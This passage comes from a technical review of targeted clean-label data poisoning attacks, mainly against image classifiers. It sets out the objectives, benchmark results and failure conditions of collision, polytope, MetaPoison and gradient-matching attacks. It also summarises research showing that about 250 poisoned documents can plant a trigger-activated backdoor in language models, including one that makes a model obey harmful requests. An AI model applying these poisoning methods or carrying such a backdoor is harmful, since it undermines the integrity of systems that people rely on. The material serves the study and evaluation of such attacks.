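| 50 | 2,500 | 23% | 24% |
| 50 | 5,000 | 10% | 19% |
| 100 | 2,500 | 59% | 38% |
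| 100 | 10,000 | 23% | 19% |
| 250 | 2,500 | 93% | 49% |
| 250 | 25,000 | 14% | 2% |

The count alone is clearly a poor measure too. With ten times as much training data, the success rate of 250 collisions fell from 93% to 14%. The larger set contains ten times as many clean images of the target's true class. It also contains clean images of the poison class, which the smaller set apparently lacked. The share was a reasonable measure for plain collisions here, but Convex Polytope's success rate followed neither the share nor the count. For plain collisions at 1% poison, the success rate stayed between 10% and 23% from ten poison examples to 500, with no clear trend. This is roughly what we would expect from outvoting if the ratio of poison examples to clean frogs decides the result.

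A theorem that Xu and colleagues borrow from Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) expresses a similar idea mathematically. It concerns the weights a model would need in order to misclassify the target. Training can settle on those weights only if the pull of the poison examples cancels the pull of the clean data away from them, and a single example can pull only so hard. The share of poison must therefore be at least:

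(average pull of a clean example) / (strongest opposing pull of one poison example)

If training on the clean data wouldn't move the model away from those weights, the minimum share of poison is zero. Otherwise, a training set ten times as large with the same mix of images needs the same share, and so ten times as many poison examples. For frog targets and networks trained from scratch, Xu and colleagues calculated average minimums of about 0.16% for the easiest poison class and 0.20% for the hardest, or 80 to 100 images out of 50,000, though reaching the minimum doesn't guarantee success.

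### Why language models gave a different answer

Recent work on language models has reached the opposite conclusion, that an attack's success depends on the number of poison examples and hardly on their share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models saw over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

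The same pattern appeared when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poison examples the attack needed.

These are backdoor attacks, and the result probably doesn't extend to collisions. Ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger, so more of it adds few examples that contradict the poison. In the fine-tuning test, the examples closest to the poison were harmful requests without the trigger, which the model had to refuse. Souly and colleagues always included as many of these as poison examples, and the clean data they added consisted of harmless instructions. The target of a collision, by contrast, is an ordinary frog, and a larger training set normally contains more frogs like it.

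When the attacker wants to damage a model's overall quality, the poison share of the training data is the more natural measure. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on partly corrupted text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage grew roughly as a power of the poison share, with an exponent that depended on the model's size and how long it had trained.

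Even then, the poison share alone may not be enough to predict the damage. In a simplified regression model that Halder and colleagues solved exactly, the exponent relating damage to poison share depends on how much data there is relative to the number of dimensions. For one setting of the model, halving a small poison share reduces the damage by about 37% if data and dimensions grow together, but by about 65% if data are plentiful relative to dimensions.

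### How many poison examples could an attacker place?

When an attacker alters images of only one class, the poisoned share of that class is more informative than the poisoned share of the whole dataset. Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that in a problem with 1,000 classes, such as ImageNet, poisoning a tenth of one class poisons only 0.01% of the data.

The difference also affects their own benchmark. In the TinyImageNet test with frozen extractors, the attacker may alter 250 of 50,000 images, which is 0.5% of the data but half of the 500 images in the poison class.

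The Google Images count mentioned earlier gives a rough idea of how many poison examples are realistic. For the ten CIFAR-10 class names, the largest source supplied an average of about eight of the first 100 results, ranging from five for "frog" to 14 for "dog". The researchers therefore regard 25 poison examples out of 250 images in a class as a large budget.

The larger poison budgets look much less realistic by this measure. An attacker would need to control between two and five of the largest sources to supply 20% of a class, the equivalent of 50 poison examples. The five largest sources together supplied between 20% of a class (for "frog") and 36% (for "dog"), less than the 40% equivalent to 100 poison examples.

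The count is only a rough guide. It covers one search engine and the top results for ten common words, and an attacker could post images on several sites at once. A rare subject might have far fewer sources, which would make a large share easier to reach. But the victim may not collect images from a source the attacker owns, so the attacker may have to publish many more poison examples than end up in the training set.

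Attackers can also plant poison on sites that anyone can edit. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Nicholas Carlini and others that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. This would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a common training dataset for language models, which is far more than 250 documents. But an attacker who wants a frog classified as a ship needs pictures of ships, and has to get enough of them into one victim's dataset to compete with the clean frog pictures there.

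## What changes when the victim retrains the extractor too?

When the extractor is frozen, the attacker's main problem is not knowing the victim's feature space. If the victim also trains the extractor on the poisoned data, even an attacker who knows its exact starting weights has this problem, because the poison examples help change the space they were designed for. Shafahi and colleagues point out that this change works against the attacker. The attack places an altered ship beside the target frog in feature space, but training adjusts the extractor until images labelled "ship" lie with the other ships.

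### A collision that training undoes

Shafahi and colleagues tested a single poison example on a small version of AlexNet that they had already trained on CIFAR-10, retraining all its layers for ten passes through the data. Before retraining, the poison example, an altered frog, overlapped in feature space with the target, an aeroplane. Afterward, the altered frog was back among the frogs, the aeroplane was still among the aeroplanes, and the decision boundary had hardly moved. They concluded that retraining had corrected the flaws in the early layers that made the collision possible.

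A toy extractor shows how this can happen. Suppose it measures two things in an image: how frog-like the shape is, and the strength of a faint noise pattern that ordinary photographs don't contain. It combines them into one feature:

feature = shape + 10 × noise

In a simple example, the extractor gives ordinary ships a feature of 0 and ordinary frogs a feature of 1, and the classifier's boundary is at 0.5. The attacker adds noise of strength 0.1 to a ship. The extractor multiplies this noise by 10, which raises the ship's feature to 1. If the extractor is frozen, no classifier can tell this ship from a frog by its feature. But if the victim trains the extractor too, training can reduce the multiplier from 10 to 0, which returns the altered ship's feature to 0 and leaves the frog's at 1. Ordinary photographs don't contain the noise, so their features stay the same and the classifier remains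 as accurate on them.

### Mixing the target into the poison

The attacker therefore needs the poison examples to share something with the target that training can't easily discard. Shafahi and colleagues overlaid a faint copy of the target on each base example before running the usual collision algorithm:

new base = 0.3 × target + 0.7 × base

They also made about 50 poison examples, each from a different base.

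In the toy example, let the extractor measure a third thing, called detail, which is the strength of markings that only the target frog has. Leaving out the noise, the feature is now:

feature = shape + w × detail

The target has a shape of 1 and a detail of 1. A ship mixed with 30% of the target has 0.3 for both. The weight w starts at 0, so the mixed ship's feature is 0.3. Training can bring it back to 0, where the other ships are, by setting w to −1. But that also moves the target to 1 − 1 = 0, among the ships. Ordinary frogs don't have the markings, so they stay at 1, and the boundary is still at 0.5.

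The real attack worked in much the same way. When the victim retrained the extractor, the decision boundary rotated by only a fraction of a degree, and the target moved across it. With a frozen extractor, the boundary had rotated by an average of 23 degrees to include the target.

The toy example also suggests why the bases have to differ. If all the poison examples came from one ship, training could use that ship's markings to move them back among the ships in feature space without moving the frog. Poison examples made from fifty different ships have little in common except the frog. In a test on one aeroplane, removing any one of the varied bases, the overlay or the collision step made an otherwise successful attack fail.

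With 50 poison examples, the attack made the network label a bird as a dog in about 60% of 30 trials. Fewer poison examples or a fainter overlay lowered the rate. In a separate test, the targets were the 50 aeroplanes that the clean network had classified correctly but with the least confidence. The attack succeeded on 70% of them, compared with 53% for random aeroplanes. Assuming 30 trials for the random targets, that gap is only about one and a half standard errors, but Xu and colleagues later also found large differences between easy and hard targets.

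The overlay makes the poison easier to see. At 30% opacity it can change a colour value by up to 76 steps, three times the generous bound in the frog-and-ship test. The researchers say people would often miss the overlay at CIFAR-10's low resolution, but concede that some altered frogs did not look clean.

The attack is also fragile. When Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated it on a similar small AlexNet, it succeeded 92% of the time. This fell to 51% when they pretrained the network in a more standard way, with random crops and flips and a different optimiser. The success rate was 7% when each colour value could change by at most 8 steps, and 4% against a ResNet-18. The original result is therefore weak evidence of how well the attack works on the networks people normally use.

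### Surrounding the target at several layers

Zhu and colleagues looked for a method that needs no overlay. Their victims started with a pretrained extractor and retrained the whole network on 500 images, including five altered ships. When the ships surrounded the frog only in the final feature space, the attack almost always failed. Aghakhani and colleagues put its success rate at under 5%.

The attack never worked on ResNet50, although the attacker's surrogates included that design, and it worked best on ResNet18, which they did not include. Zhu and colleagues suggest that only a network that generalises well can learn to tell the altered ships from the frog. By contrast, when the extractors were frozen, the more powerful networks had been easier to attack.

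Their solution is to surround the target at several depths. They divide each surrogate into blocks of layers and apply the attack to the output of every block. For Bullseye Polytope, which places the target at the average of the poison examples, the objective becomes:

Σₗ Σᵢ ‖(1/k) Σⱼ fᵢₗ(xⱼ) − fᵢₗ(t)‖² / ‖fᵢₗ(t)‖²

Here fᵢₗ(x) is the output of block l in surrogate i, and the rest is as before.

The noise trick in the toy example shows why it helps to match the target at earlier layers too. The altered ship and the frog had the same final feature, but one layer earlier their measurements of shape and noise were (0, 0.1) and (1, 0), so training could separate them by reweighting those measurements. If the poison examples already resemble the target at the earlier layer, there is less difference between them for the later layers to use. Zhu and colleagues add that the shallow parts of a network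 generalise less well than the whole, and that attacking them is like having a more varied set of surrogates.

However, the convex-hull guarantee covers only linear classifiers, so it doesn't extend to these earlier layers. The layers that follow an early block are nonlinear and can still give the target a different label from the poisons.

Even so, Convex Polytope's results improved greatly, with the attack now succeeding more than 60% of the time against every network whose design was among the surrogates. In Aghakhani and colleagues' tests, Bullseye Polytope with three dropout draws had a success rate averaging 26.75 percentage points higher than Convex Polytope's over eight networks. It took 98 minutes per target, compared with 1,180 for Convex Polytope.

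GoogLeNet was the exception, as both attacks did poorly against it. Both papers attribute this to its design, which differs from those of the surrogates. But three other designs were also missing from the surrogates, and Bullseye Polytope beat Convex Polytope on those by about 24 points. How much the victim's structure differs from the surrogates' seems to matter more than whether its exact design was among them.

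These victims retrained with a low learning rate and few images, so their feature spaces probably changed only a little. In one test, though, the victim retrained an extractor originally trained on CIFAR-10 on a different kind of data, photographs of cars on a turntable. With one photograph of the target car, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 51% of the time and Convex Polytope 34%.

### Looking ahead through training

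When the victim trains from scratch, there is no extractor to collide in. The attacker can instead treat the victim's training as part of the calculation. Write X for the poison examples and θ for all the network's weights. The attacker wants to solve two nested problems:

minimise over X: L_target(θ*(X)), where θ*(X) minimises L_train(θ; X)

L_target is the network's loss on the frog when the desired answer is "ship", and L_train is the ordinary loss on the whole training set, including the poison. An exact solution would require computing how each pixel affects the trained weights through about 100,000 training steps, which is impractical for a deep network.

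Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, look only two steps ahead. Starting from some weights θ₀, they compute:

θ₁ = θ₀ − α∇L_train(θ₀; X)

θ₂ = θ₁ − α∇L_train(θ₁; X)

They then change the ships' pixels in the direction that lowers L_target(θ₂), so that two training steps on the ships make the network slightly more likely to classify the frog as a ship. A small effect is enough if it recurs throughout training.

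The poison's effect has to hold at every stage of training and for any random starting weights. The method therefore uses 24 surrogates, each at a different stage. After every update to the pixels, each surrogate trains for one more pass through the data, and it restarts from new random weights once it reaches the last stage. Poison examples made with a single surrogate were ineffective. Restarting the surrogates raised the success rate from 51% to 60%, and looking more than two steps ahead made little difference.

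The attack also works on a pretrained network. Under conditions close to those of Shafahi and colleagues, it succeeded 100% of the time with about 25 poison examples among 50,000 images, a bound of 8 steps and no overlay.

When Huang and colleagues plotted the final feature space for a successful attack on a pretrained network, the poison examples did not collide with the target. They weren't among the target's class, yet retraining still moved the target across the decision boundary. In a network trained from scratch, the poison examples lay among the target's class in the early layers and joined their own class only in the last layer. The target drifted toward them throughout training. An attack can therefore succeed without a collision in the final feature space, and a defender who looks only for collisions could miss it.

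In most of the from-scratch tests, the attacker could also shift the images' colours slightly. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the attack succeeded between 40% and 90% of the time, depending on the network and the pair of classes. Feature collisions scored 0% at every budget the researchers tried. Poison examples made on ResNet20 worked more than 70% of the time on two other designs, but those made on VGG13 worked much less well on ResNet20. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, the attack also worked more than 15% of the time on Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that hides its models from the user.

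### Matching gradients

MetaPoison needs many surrogates, and each look-ahead requires training steps on both clean and poisoned data. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl et al., 2020) introduced a method that takes less compute and needs only one trained network.

Their starting point is the crude attack that the clean-label condition rules out, adding the frog itself to the training data with the label "ship". That would work because each training step would follow the gradient of the mislabelled frog's loss. The attacker can't add the frog, but can alter ships so that their gradients point the same way:

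minimise 1 − cos(∇L(t, "ship"), Σⱼ ∇L(xⱼ, "ship"))

The gradients are with respect to the network's weights, and their cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction. The attack matches only the direction because the gradients' lengths vary a lot during training.

A training step of size α on the poison then changes the loss on the mislabelled frog by about:

−α × (length of the frog's gradient) × (length of the poison's gradient) × cos θ

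If the angle θ between the gradients is below 90 degrees, the step brings the network closer to classifying the frog as a ship. Geiping and colleagues prove a version of this for all of training, provided the steps are small enough and the gradients stay aligned. The second condition is strong because the attacker aligns the gradients for only one fixed set of weights. Still, the average cosine of θ stayed positive throughout training in a poisoned ResNet-18, whereas it turned negative in a clean one.

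This method is closer to the polytope attacks than it looks. Consider only the last layer of a two-class network. For an image labelled "ship", the gradient for that layer's weights is the image's feature vector, multiplied by the probability p that the network gives to "frog" (the signs are opposite for the two classes). The gradient for the layer's constant terms is p alone. If the frog's gradient and the poison's total gradient point in exactly the same direction, then:

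f(t) = Σⱼ pⱼ f(xⱼ) / Σⱼ pⱼ

This is a weighted average with positive weights that sum to one, so the target is in the poison examples' convex hull. In this simple case, perfect gradient matching implies the polytope condition. Witches' Brew also matches the gradients of every other layer, and changes to those layers during training are what undid the single collision.

The attack also has to work despite the random crops and flips that victims commonly apply to training images. Poison examples computed without these changes succeeded every time against a victim who didn't use them, but only 32.5% of the time against one who did. Applying random crops and flips while computing the poison raised that rate to 91.25%.

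To see how much the objective itself matters, they kept everything else in their procedure the same and replaced gradient matching with the two feature-space objectives. These are the success rates against victims trained from scratch, with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned:

| Objective | Six-layer network, bound of 32 steps | ResNet-18, bound of 16 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86.25% | 90% |
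| Bullseye Polytope | 78.75% | 3.75% |
| Feature collision | 52.5% | 1.25% |

Feature-space attacks can therefore work when the victim trains from scratch, but they almost completely failed against the deeper network. The tighter bound may explain part of the drop, though it didn't hurt gradient matching.

Gradient matching also needed little enough compute to work on ImageNet, which has over a million training images. An attacker could make the poison in under four hours on one graphics card, compared with an estimated 500 days for MetaPoison. With a bound of 8 steps, the attack succeeded 80% of the time against a ResNet-18, but it poisoned 0.05% of the images, which is about 640, or roughly half the number in a typical ImageNet class.

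### The same test for every attack

Schwarzschild and colleagues compared the attacks on CIFAR-10, allowing each pixel value to change by at most 8 steps. The attacker used a ResNet-18 to alter 500 of the 50,000 training images, and the victim trained one of three network designs from scratch. Each figure comes from 100 trials.

| Attack | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 0% | 1% | 3% |
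| Convex Polytope | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 3% | 3% | 1% |
| Witches' Brew | 45% | 25% | 8% |

The feature-space attacks may have done no better than chance. Only Witches' Brew was a serious threat, and its success depended on the victim's design. In their own run of the same test, Geiping and colleagues got 8% on VGG11 and 45% and 36% on the other two designs. When they used two surrogates of each design instead of a single ResNet-18, the rate on VGG11 rose to 35%, while the other rates hardly changed. Much of the reason VGG11 had resisted the attack, then, was that it wasn't among the surrogates, as with frozen extractors.

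On TinyImageNet the order was reversed, with Bullseye Polytope succeeding 44% of the time from scratch and Witches' Brew 32%. I wouldn't read much into the ranking, because with only 25 trials the gap is three successes. The 44% itself is harder to dismiss, since Bullseye Polytope achieved only 1–3% in the CIFAR-10 version of this test.

The attack may have been helped by the victim's use of VGG16, the same design as the attacker's surrogate, and by the share of poison in the class: the 250 poison examples made up half of their class, compared with a tenth on CIFAR-10. Neither advantage fully explains the result, because plain collisions had both and succeeded only 4% of the time, and Convex Polytope never succeeded. Rerunning the test with a ResNet victim, or with 50 poison examples, would show which advantage mattered.

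### Planning for an unlucky retraining

Even if the victim's design is known, two training runs on the same data end with different weights, and the poison may work on one and fail on the other. He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, prepare for the run that suits the attacker least. They replace the loss on the target with the worst loss found near the surrogate's weights:

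minimise over X: max L_target(θ* + v), over all v no longer than ρ

The attacker approximates the worst v by taking one step of length ρ from the surrogate's weights θ*, in the direction that raises L_target fastest. The attacker then computes the target's gradient at that point and matches the poison's gradient to it, as in Witches' Brew. An attack that still works at the worst nearby point should also work despite small differences between training runs.

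They compared this method with earlier ones on ResNet-18 victims trained from scratch, with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned:

| Attack | Bound of 16 steps | 8 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 3.7% | 1% | 0% |
| MetaPoison | 42.5% | 28.1% | 5.2% |
| Gradient matching | 72.9% | 35.4% | 10.3% |
| Sharpness-aware gradient matching | 80.1% | 48.4% | 16.7% |

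The 72.9% for gradient matching is lower than the 90% that Geiping et al. reported at the same bound. He et al. attribute the difference to training their victims for 160 passes through the data instead of 40. If they are right, a victim can weaken the attack by training for longer.

The success rate depends somewhat on ρ. At a bound of 16 steps, it peaked at 82.1% with ρ = 0.1 and fell to 69.3% with ρ = 0.5, probably because the worst nearby network is then too unlike any that the victim would train. The method took about 157 seconds to reach 80%. Adding seven more surrogate designs raised the rate to 87.1% but took ten times as long.

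An unfamiliar network design is still a bigger obstacle than an unfavorable training run. The search covers only networks with the surrogate's design, so it doesn't directly address other designs. At a bound of 16 steps, the sharpness-aware attack succeeded 75.2% of the time on MobileNetV2, 47.6% on VGG11 and 41.5% on a pretrained vision transformer, whose design is quite unlike the surrogate's. These rates were only about 5 to 7 percentage points higher than those of ordinary gradient matching, whereas moving from ResNet-18 to VGG11 lowered the success rate by more than 30 points.

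## How often do these attacks succeed in controlled tests?

Reported success rates range from zero to 100%, largely because each paper chose its own networks, data and perturbation bound. Schwarzschild and colleagues built a benchmark that holds these choices fixed. Its tests on frozen extractors measure how much the success rate falls when the attacker doesn't have the victim's extractor.

### The benchmark

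The researchers draw the target at random from the test images and the base examples from the training images, and they use the same draws for every attack. No colour value may change by more than 8 steps out of 255. Each attack gets 100 trials.

In the CIFAR-10 version, the extractors are trained on CIFAR-100, which has different images and classes. The victim then trains a linear classifier on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of which are poison. The attacker has a single trained ResNet-18. In the white-box test, the victim uses that same network. In the black-box test, the victim uses a VGG11 or a MobileNetV2 that the attacker has never seen, and the reported figure is the average across those two architectures.

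The TinyImageNet version uses the same design. The extractors are trained on the first 100 classes and the victim's classifier on the other 100. The attack uses 250 poison examples. The attacker has a VGG16 extractor, and the unseen extractors are a ResNet-34 and a MobileNetV2.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, known extractor | CIFAR-10, unseen | TinyImageNet, known extractor | TinyImageNet, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
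| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 49% | 2% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 14% | 1% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 100% | 10.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the choice of attack greatly affects the success rate only when the attacker has the victim's feature extractor. Against unseen extractors, the three success rates differ by less than their standard error of about 2 percentage points. On TinyImageNet, Bullseye Polytope still has a clearly higher success rate than the others.

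A second table in the same paper gives lower CIFAR-10 figures for the two weaker attacks: 16% and 3.5% for collisions, and 24% and 4.5% for Convex Polytope. Their true rates against unseen extractors could therefore be about half those shown above. *SAGE* reports a recent white-box test that follows the benchmark but uses 500 poison examples. Its results agree better with the lower figure for collisions, which succeeded in 15% of 20 trials at a bound of 8 steps, 25% at 16 steps and 35% at 22 steps.

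### New weights are enough

The unseen extractors in the benchmark differ from the attacker's in both design and weights. To separate the effects of these two differences, Aghakhani and colleagues tested the benchmark's published poison examples on more extractors, including a ResNet-18 with different weights.

| Victim's extractor | Feature collision | Convex Polytope | Bullseye Polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
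| The attacker's own ResNet-18 | 22% | 33% | 85% |
| ResNet-18 with other weights | 6% | 7% | 10% |
| ResNet-34 | 4% | 5% | 8% |
| ResNet-50 | 4% | 4% | 6% |
| VGG11 | 7% | 8% | 9% |
| MobileNetV2 | 7% | 7% | 7% |

Bullseye Polytope's success rate fell from 85% to 10% when the victim's feature extractor had the same architecture as the surrogate but different weights. Changing the architecture as well lowered it by at most another four percentage points. An attacker with one surrogate therefore gains very little from knowing the victim's architecture, because the poison examples fit one particular set of weights. Knowing it probably helps an attacker more if they can train many surrogates with that architecture.

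### Successes that need no poison

Even without poisoning, a classifier sometimes gives the target the label the attacker wants. With 2,500 clean training images, the benchmark's MobileNetV2 classifier mislabels about 20% of test images and its VGG11 classifier about 25%. If these mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, a randomly chosen poison class would match the classifier's label for the target about 2.5% of the time without an attack.

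If the benchmark includes targets that clean models misclassify, chance explains about a third of the 7–8.5% success rate on unseen CIFAR-10 extractors and most of the 3.5% rate in the second table. The 10.5% success rate on TinyImageNet is better evidence of transfer, because with 100 classes even a classifier that mislabelled every image would give the attacker's label only about 1% of the time.

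Such accidental successes are common enough to matter. Xu and colleagues looked at 9,000 combinations of a target and a poison class for networks trained from scratch, and in 1,135 of them the clean model already gave the attacker's label. They removed these before comparing poison classes. (They had deliberately picked half of the targets for being hard to classify, so random targets would produce fewer.)

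### Why the original papers reported more

Before building the benchmark, Schwarzschild and colleagues re-created the original set-ups, with random targets and a network the attacker knew.

The collision test described earlier used a small AlexNet that the victim retrained in full, with no pixel bound. The Convex Polytope test used a frozen ResNet-18, five poison examples among 500 images, and a pixel bound of 25.5 steps. The researchers then changed one setting of each test at a time.

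| Change | Feature collision | Convex Polytope |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 88% |
| Victim uses ResNet-18 | 4% | 88% (no change) |
| Bound of 8 steps | 7% | 80% |
| Pre-training with scaled data, random crops and flips | 42% | 37% |
| The same, with a more usual optimiser | 51% | 12% |
| Extractor pre-trained on CIFAR-100 | 16% | 100% |
| Victim's design unknown to the attacker | 4% | 16% |
| Class pair from the original paper | 80% | 83% |

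Either a modern network or a tight pixel bound was enough to make collisions fail nearly every time. Convex Polytope coped with the tight bound but not with ordinary training practice. (The paper's text gives 19% where its table has 12%.)

Both attacks did slightly worse on the original class pairs than on random pairs, so the original pairs did not inflate the results. For Convex Polytope, the gap is within the margin of error. Bullseye Polytope, by contrast, did somewhat better on frogs and ships than on the average CIFAR-10 pair. A success rate measured on a single pair may be too high or too low for other pairs.

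These tests give no good reason to think that separate pre-training data protects the victim. The success rate for collisions fell to 16% when the extractor learned from separate data, but that test also replaced the AlexNet with a ResNet-18, on which collisions had succeeded only 4% of the time. The rate for Convex Polytope, which used a ResNet-18 throughout, rose to 100%.

An extractor trained on other classes may even help the attacker because, unlike one trained on CIFAR-10, it has not learned to keep frogs and ships apart. Better class separation might also explain why training with crops and flips hurt Convex Polytope so much. They raised the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18's test accuracy from 87% to 95%, which suggests that it separated the classes better. The CIFAR-100 extractors listed in the paper were also trained with crops and flips, yet the attack never failed against the one in this test.

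The test in which the attacker didn't know the victim's design gives little evidence of how well collisions transfer. The victim was a ResNet-18, and the attack did no better when the attacker had the ResNet-18.

The effects also don't just add up. Neither a tight bound nor separate data alone reduced Convex Polytope's success rate much, but under full benchmark conditions, with the same five poison examples among 500 images, it succeeded only 19% of the time. Much of the difference may arise because the benchmark's victim also trains its classifier for 40 passes through the data instead of ten, and with crops and flips.

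These ablations start from a network the attacker knows. In the main results of Zhu and colleagues, the attacker did not have the victim's weights and relied mainly on 18 surrogates trained on the same photographs as the victim's extractor. In that setting, Aghakhani and colleagues tightened the pixel bound to 0.03, close to the benchmark's, and Bullseye Polytope's success rate fell only from 42.5% to 33%. The pixel bound therefore explains only a modest part of the gap between 42.5% and 8.5%. The number of surrogates probably explains more, since using several roughly tripled the success of collisions and Convex Polytope on unseen extractors in the tests with 50 poison examples.

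### Flaws and real advantages

Some of these differences are flaws in the tests. Few victims would choose a small, dated network or train without crops and flips, and the attacker can't make them. The original experiments were also small. According to Schwarzschild and colleagues, the collision paper ran 30 trials per experiment and the Convex Polytope paper ran 50, each time on the same pre-trained models. With 50 trials, the standard error of a 50% success rate is 7 percentage points.

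Another flaw is training the classifier on images the extractor has already learned from. This affects the re-created Convex Polytope test more than the original, in which Zhu and colleagues trained the extractor and the classifier on separate images from the same ten classes.

Other differences are advantages that a real attacker could have. Using extra surrogates takes only more computing time. If the victim uses a public extractor, the attacker can download it, and its training data may be public too. An attacker who doesn't mind which wrong label the target gets can pick the easiest poison class. The benchmark's 8.5% success rate is for an attacker with one surrogate and 25 poison examples, so a better-equipped attacker could exceed it.

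Which group the pixel bound belongs in depends on whether people check the images. If they do, a visible change defeats the purpose of a clean-label attack. Otherwise, the attacker has little reason to stay within 8 steps. According to the benchmark paper, getting past automated checks may often matter more than looking natural.

The benchmark also favors the attacker because the attacker's and victim's extractors were trained on the same dataset. Research on evasion attacks has a similar weakness. In *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) found that supposedly black-box methods rely on the victim's training data and on knowing how many classes the victim's model has. An attacker who knew neither might succeed less often than attackers in the benchmark.

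### How exact must the attacker's copy of the target be?

All these rates apply only when the victim's model receives exactly the image the attacker used. When Schwarzschild and colleagues mirrored the target image, the success rate fell to 7% for feature collisions and 40% for Convex Polytope.

These results may exaggerate the problem because the networks in both tests were trained without flipped images. A victim who trains with random flips would probably get more similar feature vectors for a photograph and its mirror image.

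Aghakhani and colleagues tested a more natural change in the turntable experiment described earlier. With five photographs of a car, taken 72 degrees apart, Bullseye Polytope succeeded on 49.56% of unseen views. With one photograph, the rate was about a third, still far higher than for the mirrored collisions. However, the conditions favoured the attack. It used 18 surrogates and a loose pixel bound, and the photographs were shrunk from 376 by 250 pixels to 32 by 32, which removes many of the details that distinguish one view from the next. When the victim retrained the whole network, using five photographs instead of one raised the success rate by 12 percentage points.

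Computing poison from several views of the target also works for gradient matching. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects* that poison computed from one view of a car worked mainly on nearby views. With ten views, the standard attack succeeded on 82% of the remaining views. The victim was a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the data poisoned.

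They also improved the attack by matching the length of the gradients as well as their direction. If g_p is the poison's average gradient and g_t the target's, the attacker minimises:

‖g_p − g_t‖² × (1 − cos(g_p, g_t))

The poison examples are correctly labeled, so their gradients tend to be small. Even if these gradients point in the direction the attacker wants, they may be too small to outweigh those of the clean data.

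The researchers then photographed five other kinds of object from several angles in two scenes, with different backgrounds and lighting. The improved attack used 20 photographs of each object and succeeded on 55% of the remaining photographs. Without poison, the rate was zero. So an attacker needs a varied set of photographs of the object, but not the exact image.

### Easy and hard targets

An average success rate also hides large differences between targets. Xu and colleagues predict these differences from how steadily clean models classify each target. For networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, they train 100 clean models with different starting weights and check each model's answer after each of 40 passes through the data. The score is the share of these 4,000 answers that are correct:

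score = (1/MN) Σₘ Σₙ 1[model m labels the target correctly after pass n]

Here M is 100, N is 40, and the bracket is 1 if the label is correct and 0 if not. For frozen extractors, the classifier's confidence replaces the 1 or 0.

The earlier results for a known, frozen ResNet-18 use this measure. Collisions succeeded against about 1% of the steadiest targets and 28% of the least steady, while Bullseye Polytope succeeded against about 50% and 95%. Every clean model classified all of these targets correctly at the end of training, so the successes were not ordinary mistakes. Because success varies so much between targets, the benchmark's 22% for collisions is a poor predictor of success against any particular photograph.

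A single clean model's final confidence can't replace the score. In a test on networks trained from scratch, the final model classified two groups of aeroplane images with over 99.8% confidence on average. The attack succeeded on 47% of the images with very high scores and 91% of those with somewhat lower scores.

The score works better for comparing extremes than for ranking ordinary targets. Across 200 random aeroplane images, its correlation with Bullseye Polytope's success was −0.51, so it accounted for about a quarter of the variation. For gradient matching, the correlation was −0.14. On TinyImageNet, the score did not predict success consistently, which the researchers attribute to the small number of training images per class.

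One recommendation is to judge an attack by its success on the hardest targets, and another is to defend the easiest targets first. The second matters more for security because an attacker who can choose the target can also score targets by difficulty and pick an easy one.

All of these tests were white-box, because attacks that rely on surrogates succeed much less often. If the same targets are also easier to attack when the extractor is unseen, a low average success rate could hide a serious risk to a few targets. For example, if attacks succeeded half the time on a tenth of targets and 4% of the time on the rest, the average would be 8.6%, about what Bullseye Polytope scored on unseen CIFAR-10 extractors.

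### Newer tests on unseen victims

More recent tests on unseen designs use gradient matching, where the victim trains the whole network. On the from-scratch version of the benchmark, Chen and colleagues used one ResNet-18 surrogate and succeeded 42% of the time on MobileNetV2 and 20% on VGG11, compared with 36% and 8% for the standard attack in their table. With four ResNet-18 surrogates, the success rate rose to 57% on MobileNetV2 but stayed about the same on VGG11, at 19%.

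With a looser bound of 16 steps and ten views of a car, poison made on a VGG11 worked 80% of the time on ResNet-18 and 74% on MobileNetV2. It worked 61% of the time on LeViT-384, which uses attention layers, and 41% on Swin V2, a vision transformer. Models of the same four designs trained without poison gave the attacker's label about 1% of the time or less.

These rates are far above Bullseye Polytope's 8.5% on unseen frozen extractors, though the attacks, poison budgets and targets all differ. One possible reason is that the poison can change the extractor when the victim trains it from scratch, but not when it is frozen.

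The victim's training routine can matter as much as its architecture. The standard attack's success on the car views fell from 82% to 12% when the attacker prepared for random crops and flips that the victim didn't use, and to 39% when the victim used them but the attacker hadn't prepared for them.

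## Do collisions also work against image generators, vision-language models and search systems?

Every victim so far has been an image classifier, but a collision requires just a feature extractor (usually called an encoder in research on the systems below) and a later component that receives only the encoder's output. If an altered ship has almost the same vector as a frog, that component will treat it much like a frog, whether the component is a linear classifier, a language model or the ranking step of a search engine.

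### Captions instead of labels

In a vision-language model, a vision encoder turns a picture into vectors, a connector converts these into inputs for a language model, and the language model generates answers to questions about the picture. Developers often adapt such a model by training it on pictures with matching descriptions while keeping the encoder frozen. The attacker then faces the same frozen-extractor setting as before, with descriptions in place of class labels.

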